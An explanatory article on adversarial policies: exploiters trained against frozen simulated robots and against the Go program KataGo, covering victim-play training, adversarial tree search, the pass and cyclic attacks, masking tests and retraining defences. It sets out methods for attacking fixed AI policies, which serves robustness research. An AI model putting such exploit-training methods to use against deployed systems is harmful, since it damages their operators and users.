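# Adversarial policies that beat superhuman game programs and lose to amateurs

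## What is an adversarial policy, and what makes these results odd?

An adversarial policy is a game player trained to beat one particular opponent. A policy is a rule, nowadays usually a neural network, that maps a position to a choice of move. The opponent stays fixed and is called the victim. The player trained against it is called the exploiter or, in the papers, the adversary. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained exploiters against simulated robots that wrestle and take penalty kicks. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, then used the method against KataGo, at the time the strongest public Go program.

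In Go, the exploiter beats KataGo in more than 97 per cent of games, even when KataGo has enough computing time to outplay any human. Yet a Go novice on the research team beat the exploiter.

The exploiter beats KataGo but loses to a weak human player, so its wins must come from some specific weakness in KataGo. Wang and colleagues wanted this combination of results. If the exploiter had simply been a better Go player than KataGo, its wins would have been ordinary progress, and they would have hesitated to call them an attack. Go has roughly 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions and nobody can compute perfect play, so every program must make mistakes in some positions. The results are odd because such a poor player can steer game after game into positions where KataGo makes mistakes, and because training it took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

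### Best responses and exploitability

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, which means that whatever one side wins, the other loses. Rock-paper-scissors is a simpler example. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, a player who picks each throw at random with equal probability averages zero against any opponent. When both players do this, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing strategy alone. The average score that both sides can guarantee themselves this way is called the value of the game, which is zero here.

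Now take a player who throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The strategy that scores highest against a given opponent is the best response to it, and the best response to this player is to throw paper always. It wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 1/4. That gain is the rock-lover's exploitability. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, give the general form. If v\* is the value of the game to a player, π the player's policy and b(π) the best response to it, the player's shortfall is

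$$\delta(\pi) = v^{*} - v(\pi, b(\pi))$$

and the exploitability of a pair of policies is the average of the two players' shortfalls. A player with a shortfall of zero can publish its strategy and lose nothing by it.

The always-paper player does well against the rock-lover but has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, because anyone who throws scissors beats it every time. The equal mix can't be exploited, but it only breaks even against the rock-lover. In this small game, a player who exploits one opponent as much as possible becomes exploitable by others. It is harder to tell whether this is also true in a game as complex as Go.

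Rock-paper-scissors is also the standard example of non-transitivity, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In a transitive game, all policies can be ranked so that the higher always beats the lower. Most people assume that sport and board games work like this, and rating systems such as Elo, which turn a gap in points into a predicted chance of winning, depend on that assumption. The Go triangle is a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors, in a game that had seemed transitive.

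Nobody can compute exploitability exactly for large games, because finding a true best response means searching the whole tree of possible games. However, an exploiter's win rate gives a lower bound. Suppose each player takes each colour half the time, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. The value of Go is then one half by symmetry, so an exploiter that wins 97 per cent of its games against KataGo shows that KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.5.

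That verdict is too harsh, as Timbers and colleagues show with a chess example. A strong player who loses to one very clever line of play has the same exploitability as a player who always resigns, yet nobody would call them equals. They propose also considering how hard the exploit is to learn, for instance how much training it takes. Wang and colleagues therefore report how much computing their exploiters required alongside the win rates.

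### What changes when the opponent stands still

Training against a fixed opponent differs from learning to play a game well. In a two-player game, the result of a move depends on the other side's reply, and an opponent that is still learning keeps changing how it replies. Once the victim's policy is frozen, its replies become part of the environment, like gravity in a robot simulator.

Gleave and colleagues write this out. Let T(s, a, a′) give the chances of each next position when the exploiter plays a and the victim plays a′ in position s. If the victim draws its action from a fixed policy π<sub>v</sub>, the exploiter faces new rules of motion

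$$T_{\alpha}(s, a) = T(s, a, a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi_{v}(\cdot \mid s)$$

with the victim folded into them. What remains is a single-player decision problem, and standard reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) can work on it. The best policy in this single-player problem is exactly the best response to the victim.

In such training, the exploiter is rewarded only for its results against the victim. It isn't penalized for a move that would lose at once to any other opponent if the victim fails to punish it, and it isn't rewarded for skill in situations that never arise against the victim. The training therefore gives no reason to expect a good all-round player, although it could produce one if the victim had no usable flaws, since playing well might then be the only way to win.

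Gleave and colleagues argue that a frozen opponent is realistic because engineers in safety-critical fields normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that further training cannot introduce new faults. A downloaded Go program is also fixed.

### The rules of Go, in brief

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones never move. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty intersections next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and takes its stones off the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move.

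Much of the game depends on whether a surrounded group can survive. An eye is an empty point, or a small pocket of them, enclosed by the group. The opponent can capture a group with one eye by filling all its outside liberties and then the eye. A group with two separate eyes cannot be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both at once, and a stone played into either of them alone has no liberties and captures nothing. Players call a group alive if it can make two eyes or otherwise escape capture, and dead if it cannot, even while its stones are still on the board.

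A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each side gets a point for every intersection it occupies or surrounds. White, who moves second, also receives a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points. The player with the higher total wins, regardless of the margin.

Human Go players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The Tromp-Taylor rules, written for computer play, don't include this step, so a stray enemy stone left inside a territory can stop that territory from counting. Wang and colleagues used a version that removes enemy stones only where an algorithm can prove that the surrounding group is safe. KataGo had trained on these rules more than on any other set.

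When players of unequal strength meet, the weaker one may begin with handicap stones already on the board. Wang and colleagues judge that a professional given nine stones, a very large handicap, would win practically every game against any opponent, human or machine.

### How KataGo plays and learns

KataGo is a free, open-source program by David Wu. He recounts in Jane Street's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that he began it as a personal research project outside his work at the trading firm. Its design follows DeepMind's AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero started from random play, knowing only the rules, and went on to beat the leading chess and shogi programs.

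A program of this type has a neural network with two main outputs. The policy head gives each legal move a probability, a first guess at what is worth playing. The value head estimates who will win from the current position. Either can be wrong, so the program runs a tree search on top of the network.

The search builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step starts at the current position and walks down the tree until it reaches a position that is not there yet, which the network then evaluates. At every fork the walk takes the move c with the highest score under a formula that Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, sets out as

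$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(c)}$$

Here V(c) is the average value found so far below move c, P(c) is the probability the policy head gives that move, N(c) is the number of earlier walks through it, and N is the number of walks through all the moves from the same position. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that have a high probability from the policy head but have been explored little so far. When the search stops, the program normally plays the move it explored most.

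The number of search steps per move is called the number of visits. With one visit, the program plays from the policy head without search. More visits make it stronger, but the policy head still guides the search. Suppose the search has made 100 walks, 80 of them through a move to which the policy head gave a probability of one half. The second term for that move is now about 0.07, while for an untried move with a probability of one in a thousand it is about 0.01. The search will keep passing over the unlikely move as long as the favoured move's value holds up, and that value comes from the same network. A blind spot in the network can therefore persist through a good deal of search.

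The network learns from self-play, that is, from games in which the program takes both sides. After each game, training pushes the value head towards the actual result and the policy head towards the spread of moves that the search preferred. For AlphaZero the quantity to minimise is

$$(z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where z is the result, v the predicted value, **π** the search's distribution over moves and **p** the policy head's. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small. Because search usually improves on the raw policy, copying the search makes the policy better, and the next search then starts from a better place. The recipe works for several games, but each trained network is a specialist: *Learning to Play (2026)* notes that one trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

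Wu's main contribution was to reduce the computation needed to train a strong Go program. KataGo's first main run played 4.2 million games in 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors. It produced a stronger program than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation. Part of the reduction came from training KataGo to predict the final score and the owner of each point on the board, as well as the winner. After a loss, these extra targets show which region the network misjudged, which the result alone does not. Volunteers have since carried the training much further, and the version that Wang and colleagues attacked had been trained for over 15,000 processor-days.

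The claim that KataGo beats top professionals rests on an estimate rather than a match. Wang and colleagues started from ELF OpenGo's record of 20 wins in 20 games against four professionals from the world's top 30, then linked it to KataGo through a chain of results between programs. They estimated that the attacked version plays at the level of a weak professional without search and above every human from about 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, they put it at 4,500 Elo, against 3,845 for the best human player of the time. The chain assumes that Elo is transitive at high levels of play, although the paper's main finding is a failure of transitivity. But the programs in the chain learned in much the same way and were playing ordinary Go, so the assumption is far safer for them than for an exploiter, and the margin of more than 600 points allows for a large error.

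### Why self-play looked like a safeguard

Self-play seems to have a built-in way of correcting flaws. If one copy of the program finds a trick that beats the other, training rewards the trick, and soon afterwards it rewards whatever counters the trick. Flaws that are easy to find should therefore disappear early. Similarly, image classifiers become harder to fool after training on images made to fool them, though this method has drawbacks.

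Theory also supports the hope. Wang and colleagues cite proofs, the oldest from 1951, that idealised versions of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, which nobody can exploit in a zero-sum game. In the 1951 procedure, called fictitious play, each player responds as well as possible to the average of everything the opponent has done so far. In rock-paper-scissors, the averages approach one third for each move.

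Averaging over past strategies keeps a learner from going in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that responds only to its latest self goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and never gets any harder to beat. *ApproxED (2023)*, a paper on games with continuous choices, reports that in practice, earlier methods for finding equilibria usually cycle or diverge.

Actual AlphaZero-style training falls between these cases. The newest network generates the games, and Wu trained KataGo on a moving window of recent samples, which held about 22 million of some 241 million by the end of the main run. Neither side computes a best response. The network takes small steps based on positions from its own games, in which both players play the same way. KataGo adds random noise to the first move of each search so that it sometimes tries something unexpected, but noise is unlikely to produce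 a plan that needs dozens of strange moves in a row, each of which looks bad by itself. If the plan never appears in its games, the network doesn't learn how to answer it.

Some theorists hold that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, so cycles would be rare at KataGo's level. Experience seemed to support this. After KataGo's release in 2019, enthusiasts and professionals used it as a sparring partner and analysis tool. As far as Wang and colleagues could establish, nobody had exploited the weaknesses they later found in their training runs.

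## How did exploiters beat simulated robots without learning to fight?

Gleave and colleagues used victims that another team had trained. Adam Gleave told the podcast host Filan (2020) that this seemed fairer, because nobody could say his group had trained them badly. For *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), most of them at OpenAI, had designed a set of two-player contests between simulated robots and published the trained players. They wanted to show that a simple game against an improving opponent can produce complicated skills.

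### The contests and the victims

The contests run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The robots come in two bodies: a humanoid with two legs and 17 powered joints, and an "ant" with four legs and 8 powered joints. At each time step a player's network receives the state of its own body and the positions of the opponent's joints, and then chooses how to drive its own joints. Gleave and colleagues used three games:

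- In *You Shall Not Pass*, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it.
- In *Kick and Defend*, a kicker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper, who has to stay close to the goal.
- In *Sumo*, two wrestlers share a round arena, and the winner is the one still standing after the other has fallen. There is a version for humanoids and a version for ants.

Bansal and colleagues trained both sides of each game together. For the first 10 to 15 per cent of training, the players also earned points for basics such as standing up and moving forward, because a robot that cannot walk rarely wins by chance. These points were gradually removed until only the result counted. Each player practised against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent, since training against the newest version let one side get too far ahead for the other to catch up. Blockers learned to raise their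 arms, runners learned to duck past them, and kickers learned to feint.

The same team had already seen mild specialisation. Pairs of players trained together for very long became good against each other's habits but did less well against opponents from a different training run.

Gleave and colleagues took eleven agents from this collection: one runner, three kickers, three humanoid wrestlers and four ants. Each had trained for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps.

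### Training an exploiter

Each exploiter started as a random network and played one frozen victim over and over. The attackers could play the victim as often as they liked but did not use the victim's weights. The exploiter received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie.

The learning algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Bansal and colleagues had also used for the victims. PPO plays a batch of games, then makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less likely. To keep one lucky batch from changing the policy too much, it maximises

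$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\right)\right]$$

Here A<sub>t</sub> estimates how much better the action at time t was than the policy's usual result from that position, and ρ<sub>t</sub> is the action's new probability divided by its old one. Because ε was 0.2, raising a good action's probability above 1.2 times its old value doesn't improve the objective any further until the next batch.

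Each exploiter trained for 20 million time steps, between 1.5 and 3 per cent as many as the victims had. This took about eight hours on four processor cores. For each victim, the team trained five exploiters from different random starts and kept the best.

Gleave told Filan that he had not expected this to work, because a random network almost never beats a competent player and so the reward seemed to have nothing to build on. His co-author Michael Dennis insisted on trying. They also tried a seemingly easier route, taking the victim's old training partner, which already won many of its games, and training it further against the frozen victim. It did not improve. Gleave thinks self-play had brought the two players to a local equilibrium, where no small change to either one helps. A network that starts elsewhere can find a win that small changes from that equilibrium would not reach.

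### Winning from the floor

In slides for a talk, Gleave and colleagues give win rates against one victim from each humanoid game, for a normal opponent and for the exploiter:

| Game | Normal opponent wins | Exploiter wins |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 48% | 86% |
| Kick and Defend | 80% | 93% |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 71% | 63% |

The exploiting blocker drops to the ground, stays there and twists its limbs into an odd posture, and the runner falls over though the two never touch. The exploiting goalkeeper also stays on the ground and doesn't try to save the ball, and the kicker often fails to shoot properly or loses its balance.

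The attack did worse in Sumo, where a player that falls loses, so the exploiter can't use this trick. Instead, it kneels in a stable position in the middle of the arena. One of the three victims fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the exploiter won 62 and 45 per cent of games, less than normal opponents did.

The Kick and Defend result is less impressive than it looks in the table, because the goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker fails to score. Goalkeepers that moved at random, or did not move at all, won 30 to 50 per cent of the time. Gleave suspects an exploiting kicker would be harder to train, since it would have to make the goalkeeper fail and still score.

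In You Shall Not Pass, part of the runner's weakness may come from a difference in the rules. Bansal and colleagues gave a blocker the full reward for stopping the runner only if the blocker was still standing at the end, and none if it had fallen. Gleave and colleagues counted every stopped runner as a win for the blocker, so their exploiter could win after falling, which the runner's training partners had been discouraged from doing.

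Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, though. A blocker that goes limp or thrashes about at random also ends up on the ground in a way that no skilled blocker would, but these two beat the runner in less than 1 per cent of games. The exploiter had found particular postures that brought the runner down.

### Blindfolding the victim

If the exploiter doesn't touch the runner, it must be affecting the runner through what the runner observes. Gleave and colleagues tested this by hiding the exploiter from the runner.

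The numbers that enter the runner's network fall into two parts, one for its own body and one for the positions of the opponent's joints. The team replaced the second part with constant values, typical of an opponent at the start of a game. They did not retrain the network or change its weights. This "masked" runner behaves as if the blocker were always standing where it began. They then played it against the same two blockers as before, with these results:

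| | Normal blocker wins | Exploiter wins |
|---|---|---|
| Runner sees its opponent | 48% | 86% |
| Masked runner | 78% | 1% |

A masked runner, which cannot see its opponent, does worse against a normal blocker because it cannot dodge. Against the exploiter, it wins 99 per cent of its games. The physics, the runner's body and the exploiter are unchanged, so the exploiter must normally win because the runner sees its opponent's joint positions, not because the exploiter physically blocks the runner. The other games showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

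A perfectly rational decision-maker never expects to do worse with more information, since it can ignore what doesn't help. The runner's network evidently had not learned when to ignore its opponent.

Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, compares the pattern to rock-paper-scissors. The normal blocker beats the masked runner, the masked runner beats the exploiter, the exploiter beats the ordinary runner, and the ordinary runner beats the normal blocker. The comparison is inexact, because the last result is only 52 per cent to 48 and runners never play each other. Still, the results rule out any single ranking of the two blockers, since the exploiter is far better against a runner that can see and the normal blocker is far better against one that cannot.

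The 1 per cent is also the clearest sign in these experiments of how narrow the exploiter is. It had learned almost nothing about physically stopping a runner, so it had no other way to win once the team removed the one channel through which it worked.

### Why does the victim stumble?

To see how the exploiter affects the victim's network, Gleave and colleagues recorded the network's activations (the values of its internal units) over 20,000 time steps against each opponent. They fitted a statistical model to the activations produced by a normal opponent, then measured how probable the activations produced by the other opponents were under that model. The activations the exploiter produced were the least probable, and they were also more spread out than those produced by a random opponent.

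This supports the idea that the exploiter pushes the network into states it seldom reached in training. It does not fully explain the falls, because the random blocker produced activations that were almost as improbable and hardly ever won. In humanoid Sumo, the measure distinguishes between opponents even less well, since some normal opponents produced activations as improbable as the random one did.

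Gleave offered Filan a more specific guess, though he said he did not really know the cause. If the way a goalkeeper faces usually predicts which way it will dive, a kicker trained in self-play could learn to step to the other side. An exploiter that exaggerates that pose may then trigger such a large response that the kicker loses its balance. Nobody in these experiments traced a fall to a particular cue.

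Another hypothesis is that victims are easier to beat when the exploiter controls more of their input. Image classifiers, similarly, tend to be easier to fool when their images have more pixels. A humanoid opponent accounts for 24 of the numbers the victim observes, and an ant for 15. Exploiters won much less often in ant Sumo than in humanoid Sumo, which is consistent with this hypothesis. But the ant's stability could also explain the difference. An ant has four legs and a low centre of mass, and Gleave points out that it stays up even when its joints apply a constant force, while a humanoid has to balance all the time. Filan suggested separating the two explanations by matching an exploiting ant against a humanoid victim. Gleave and colleagues had no ready-made victims for that match, so either explanation could still account for the ant result.

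### Retraining the runner

The obvious defence is to train the victim against the exploiter. Gleave and colleagues trained the runner in You Shall Not Pass for another 20 million time steps. In one version it played only the exploiter, and in the other it played either the exploiter or a normal blocker, chosen at random for each game.

Both runners learned to deal with the exploiter, whose win rate fell to around 10 per cent. The runner that had practised only against the exploiter forgot how to play against a normal blocker. The one with mixed practice kept most of its ability, but the normal blocker now beat it in 57 per cent of games, up from 48. This small loss is consistent with Gleave's guess about cues. If the runner had been relying on cues that are useful against honest blockers but easy to fake, learning to rely on them less would make it play worse in ordinary games.

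The team then froze the retrained runners and trained new exploiters against them. The new exploiters won at least as often as the first one had, but they did it by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner. Retraining had removed one weakness but left another, though a less strange one, since tripping physically stops an opponent. According to the slides, a new exploiter beat a retrained runner in 88 per cent of games and still beat the original runner in 76 per cent. An exploiter's trick can therefore work against a network it didn't train against, at least when that network is closely related to the one it did.

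Gleave and colleagues suggested continuing this process with a growing and more varied pool of opponents.

### Later exploiters

The work that soon followed mostly changed the exploiter's objective. At the USENIX security conference in 2021, Xian Wu and colleagues added a second term to PPO. As Gleave and colleagues describe it, the term compares what the victim observes and does under the exploiter's current policy with what it would observe and do if that policy changed. Wu and colleagues demonstrated the method on simulated Pong. The same year, Guo, Wu and colleagues dropped the assumption that the exploiter's gain must equal the victim's loss in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*. They reported that exploiters trained with their new objective did significantly better.

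More recent methods give the exploiter more detailed guidance. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, have a language model write several candidate reward functions, train an exploiter briefly on each, and let a second language model pick the best one to build on in the next round. They also search for the moments when a bad action harms the victim most and give the exploiter extra reward there. They report higher success rates than earlier methods. In humanoid Sumo, however, their reward functions penalise the exploiter for tilting and reward it for unbalancing the other wrestler. Staying upright and unbalancing an opponent are ordinary wrestling skills, so a win by this exploiter is weaker evidence about narrow strategies than a win by one that learned from the result alone.

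Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, went furthest from normal play. Their exploiters are bystanders, such as units in the strategy game StarCraft II that belong to neither side. The bystanders cannot see the victim's score, so they learn from visible signs of failure, such as damage to the victim or delay in its task. Peng and colleagues report that the bystanders cut victims' win rates by 87 to 96 per cent on four StarCraft maps, and by 80 and 40 per cent in two driving scenarios. The existing defences they tried did not stop the attack. These figures can't be compared directly with those for the falling blocker, because a bystander on a motorway may simply be in the way, and without something like the masking test it is hard to tell whether the victim was obstructed or confused.

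On the defending side, *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes contests between two robots in which a robot loses immediately if it breaks a safety constraint. It evaluates the robots' policies by how exploitable they are.

### Were the victims simply weak?

These wins may not be very surprising, since a two-legged simulated robot is always close to falling and a clumsy player can be beaten by a crude trick. The poor results against four-legged ants give this objection some support.

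There is evidence that the victims were not simply fragile. Bansal and colleagues exposed a humanoid trained in Sumo to simulated wind, which it had never encountered. It stayed up for an average of 372 time steps in the weakest wind and 123 in the strongest before falling, compared with 179 and 95 for a humanoid trained only to walk. The masked runner is better evidence here. It crossed the line in 99 per cent of its games against the exploiter, so it could run well when its own reactions did not upset it.

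The complaint about skill is harder to answer. Gleave conceded to Filan that his group had not attacked any truly state-of-the-art policy, and that the simulated kickers were "not about to win the World Cup". He called it an open question whether the method would work on a program like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which had beaten top human players. He suspected that a Go network playing without search could be fooled. He expected the attack to become much harder if the network also used tree search, because the exploiter would have to mislead a program that can look ahead to the consequences of its mistake. KataGo, which can play with or without search, made it possible to test both predictions.

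## How is an exploiter trained against one Go program?

Wang and colleagues kept the basic setup of the robot experiments but replaced the learning algorithm, PPO, with KataGo's own training code, modified so that the exploiter plays against KataGo rather than against itself. Like KataGo, the exploiter therefore has a policy head, a value head and a tree search.

In a game, the exploiter can only place stones or pass, like any other player. The attacker can also feed any position to the victim's network and read the output, but cannot see the network's weights. Wang and colleagues call this gray-box access. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this access, even if the program is a commercial product.

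### Victim-play

Training of this kind is called victim-play. It repeats four steps:

1. The exploiter and the current victim play a batch of games. About a third of them use the full 19-by-19 board, and the rest use smaller ones.
2. The training code keeps only the positions where the exploiter was to move. For each one it stores the spread of moves that the exploiter's search preferred and the way the game ended.
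3. The exploiter's policy head and value head learn from these records just as KataGo's do in self-play.
4. Once the exploiter wins more than a set share of its games, a stronger victim replaces the current one.

Self-play uses both sides' moves, but here the victim's moves would teach the exploiter to imitate KataGo.

The exploiter's network starts with random weights because the attacker has no access to KataGo's weights and can't copy them. Wang and colleagues also hoped that a random start would push the exploiter to look for weaknesses instead of becoming a slightly better KataGo. But, as with the robots, a long run of early losses gives the network little to learn from. KataGo's extra training targets, such as the final score, help because the exploiter can learn something about Go from them even when it loses.

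The last thing that helps the exploiter learn is the order of its victims, which the paper calls a curriculum. KataGo's developers publish checkpoints from its entire training history, so Wang and colleagues could start with a weak version and work upwards. They did this twice. One run produced a pass exploiter, which tricks KataGo into passing too early, and the other produced a cyclic exploiter, which captures a large ring of stones.

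The pass exploiter first trained against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, then against five later ones, moving on each time its win rate exceeded 50 per cent. None of these victims used search. In a separate test, the first checkpoint lost every game to a program that placed stones at random and passed whenever passing would win, so an exploiter starting as a random network probably had some wins to learn from right away.

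The cyclic exploiter trained against victims patched to prevent such easy wins. Its curriculum began with a much weaker victim, a tiny network from early in KataGo's training, and went through eleven checkpoints that played without search. After that, the victim's network stayed the same while its search increased in steps from 2 visits per move to 131,072. From the 2-visit victim onwards, the exploiter had to win 75 per cent of its games before moving up.

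To use these checkpoints, an attacker needs access to the program's earlier, weaker versions as well as the finished one. If a company releases only the finished program, the attacker would have to find another way to make the early games winnable.

### Searching against a known opponent

On the opponent's turns, an ordinary tree search uses the searcher's own network to find the reply that is worst for the searcher. This assumes that the opponent chooses moves the same way the searcher does, which is false in victim-play. The attacker can do better by using the victim's network to predict the victim's moves. Wang and colleagues call this method adversarial Monte Carlo tree search.

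At a position x where the victim is to move, the search picks the next position c by drawing a move at random from the victim's policy head π<sup>v</sup>:

$$c \sim \pi^{v}(x)$$

At a position where the exploiter is to move, the search takes the c with the highest score under a formula much like KataGo's own:

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\hat\pi(x)[c]\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

As in KataGo's formula, the first term is an average value and the second is a bonus for moves the search has explored little. Here π̂(x)[c] is the probability the exploiter's policy head assigns to the move, α is a constant, and S measures how much of the tree lies at or below a position. For a move not yet in the tree, the search uses the average value of the current position minus a penalty that grows with the total probability of the moves already tried.

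Both S and the average use a special weighting:

$$w(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the exploiter is to move or the game is over} \\ 0 & \text{if the victim is to move and the game is not over} \end{cases}$$

S(c) is the sum of these weights at and below c. Positions where the victim is to move add nothing to the sum unless the game has ended there, probably because the exploiter's network has trained only on its own turns and its estimates for the victim's turns would be unreliable. After the search, the exploiter plays each move with a probability proportional to S(c)<sup>1/τ</sup>. A low τ makes it almost certain to play the most explored move.

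A small made-up game tree shows what difference this makes. The exploiter can play A, a solid move, or B, a careless one. Move A gives the exploiter a 30 per cent chance of winning whatever the victim does. Move B leaves the exploiter with no chance if the victim plays the refutation, but the victim's policy head gives that reply a probability of only 0.1. The victim's other reply, with probability 0.9, is a mistake that gives the exploiter a 90 per cent chance of winning.

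Say the tree so far holds 4 positions below A where the exploiter is to move, and 10 such positions below B: nine after the mistake and one after the refutation. The average value of A is 0.3, and the average value of B is (9 × 0.9 + 0)/10 = 0.81. Counting the starting position, S(x) is 15. If the exploiter's policy head gives each move a probability of one half and α is 1.1, the scores are

$$A:\; 0.3 + 1.1 \times 0.5 \times \frac{\sqrt{14}}{5} \approx 0.71 \qquad\quad B:\; 0.81 + 1.1 \times 0.5 \times \frac{\sqrt{14}}{11} \approx 1.00$$

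The next walk goes through B. If the search stopped here with τ = 1, the exploiter would play B with probability 10/14, or 71 per cent.

An ordinary search would choose A, because it would find the victim's refutation of B and keep returning to it, and B's average would fall towards zero. This is the right way to play against a good opponent, and B is the right move only if the opponent is known to miss the refutation nine times out of ten.

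### When the victim searches too

Sampling from the policy head gives a perfect model of a victim that plays without search, but it underestimates the strength of a victim that searches. In the example, a victim that looks a few moves ahead might always find the refutation, while the exploiter's search would still assign it a probability of one in ten.

Wang and colleagues' recursive variant corrects this by running the victim's whole search at every victim turn in the exploiter's tree. This multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits, so an exploiter with 600 visits facing a victim with 4,096 would need about 2.5 million visits for a single move. The team therefore trained both exploiters with the sampling variant and used the recursive one only in some tests.

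Surprisingly, the recursive variant did no better than the one that needs less compute when the finished cyclic exploiter played victims with up to 128 visits. One plausible explanation is that the training games were played against the real, searching victim. The exploiter's value head could learn from the results which positions that victim misplays, even if the tree was too optimistic about individual replies. The exploiter did best with 128 to 600 visits per move of its own, and beyond that its results stayed level or got slightly worse.

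Recursively simulating the victim's search, even with few visits, may still help against very strong victims. The cyclic exploiter lost 9 of 50 games to KataGo with a million visits per move, and in five of those losses a Go expert on the team found a point where the exploiter had a certain win but missed it. Wang and colleagues reran the exploiter's search at the last such point in each game. The search found a winning move in two of the five positions when it simulated the victim with 10 visits, in three with 100 visits, and in all five with 100,000. Simulating the victim with 100 visits adds about 60,000 visits to each of the exploiter's moves, far fewer than the victim's million.

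### What the training cost

Wang and colleagues measured computing in GPU-days, each one day of work by a single V100 graphics processor.

| | Pass exploiter | Cyclic exploiter | Attacked KataGo network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network size | 6 blocks | 6 blocks | 40 blocks |
| Training games | 92,000 | 1.01 million | 56.6 million |
| GPU-days | 20.4 | 2,223.2 | at least 15,881 |
| Share of KataGo's GPU-days | 0.13% | 14.0% | – |

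A block is a group of layers, and evaluating a position takes about 48 times as much arithmetic with the 40-block network as with the 6-block one. The exploiter uses more computation than this comparison suggests, because its search also runs the victim's large network whenever the victim is to move.

Training the cyclic exploiter took 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, but less than 2 per cent as many games. Most of that computing went to running the victim late in the curriculum, when KataGo was searching many thousands of positions for every move. Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, a checkpoint trained with 4.7 per cent of KataGo's computing already won 65 per cent of games, and one trained with 7.6 per cent won 94 per cent. The rest of the training raised this to 95.7 per cent.

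Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's total training compute by extrapolating from an earlier run with known hardware, because volunteers did much of the training on their own machines. They believe the true figure is higher, which would make the exploiters' compute a smaller share of it.

### A parallel attack on AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, developed nearly the same method at about the same time. Their search also draws the opponent's moves from the opponent's policy head. They wanted a general way to estimate exploitability, so they first tested the method on games small enough for exploitability to be calculated exactly. In seven card and pursuit games, against opponents already close to equilibrium, the learned exploiter gained 95 to 99.9 per cent of what a true best response would have gained.

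In Go, they attacked two replicas of AlphaZero whose value heads had been trained differently. Both played with 800 search steps per move. An exploiter trained against the full-strength replica from the beginning won roughly 20 per cent of games against one and 40 per cent against the other. With a curriculum that started at a single search step and rose in stages to 800, they reported a win rate of around 90 per cent. Wang and colleagues used the training curves in the same paper to estimate a win rate of 90 per cent against AlphaZero without search and 65 per cent at 800 visits. By either account, the curriculum raised the win rate substantially.

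The replica that lost 20 per cent of its games to its exploiter was the weaker of the two in direct play, winning only 23 per cent of games against the other. Timbers and colleagues take this as a sign that a stronger program can be easier to exploit. The evidence is thin, because the curriculum later raised the win rate so much that the gap between 20 and 40 per cent may mostly reflect how easily each exploiter got started.

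Their poker results give another reason to treat such numbers as minimums, and not to conclude that a program is safe because an attack of this kind failed. Against a reconstruction of Slumbot, a strong poker program, their exploiter won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind (the standard forced bet) per hand. An older poker-specific method, which its designers had restricted to passive play in the first two betting rounds, won about 4,020 against the original Slumbot. If the reconstruction was faithful, the learned exploiter missed more than two thirds of the available gain.

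The strength of the AlphaZero replicas is also uncertain, since they never played a human and outsiders cannot run them. Wang and colleagues used three chains of comparison to estimate the replica's strength at 800 visits, and the estimates ranged from that of a top-300 human player to slightly above that of the best human. KataGo was a better-documented target, and anyone can download it and repeat the attack.

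### Winning by passing

The pass exploiter won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network of the time, which played without search. According to the team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the exploiter takes a small territory in one corner and lets KataGo surround everything else. It also scatters weak stones across KataGo's area, most of which KataGo could easily capture. KataGo passes before capturing them, the exploiter passes too, and the game ends. Under the computer rules, the exploiter gets its corner, while KataGo gets nothing for the empty points of an area that still contains enemy stones.

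Wang and colleagues examined KataGo's predictions in 250 of these games. KataGo passed and lost in 247, and in the other three it did not pass and won. After its last stone in each game, its value head estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.

Other networks can judge these positions correctly. The exploiter's much smaller network predicted the final score on its second-to-last move with a typical error of less than 2 points, compared with more than 220 for KataGo. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo's self-play games never included positions like these.

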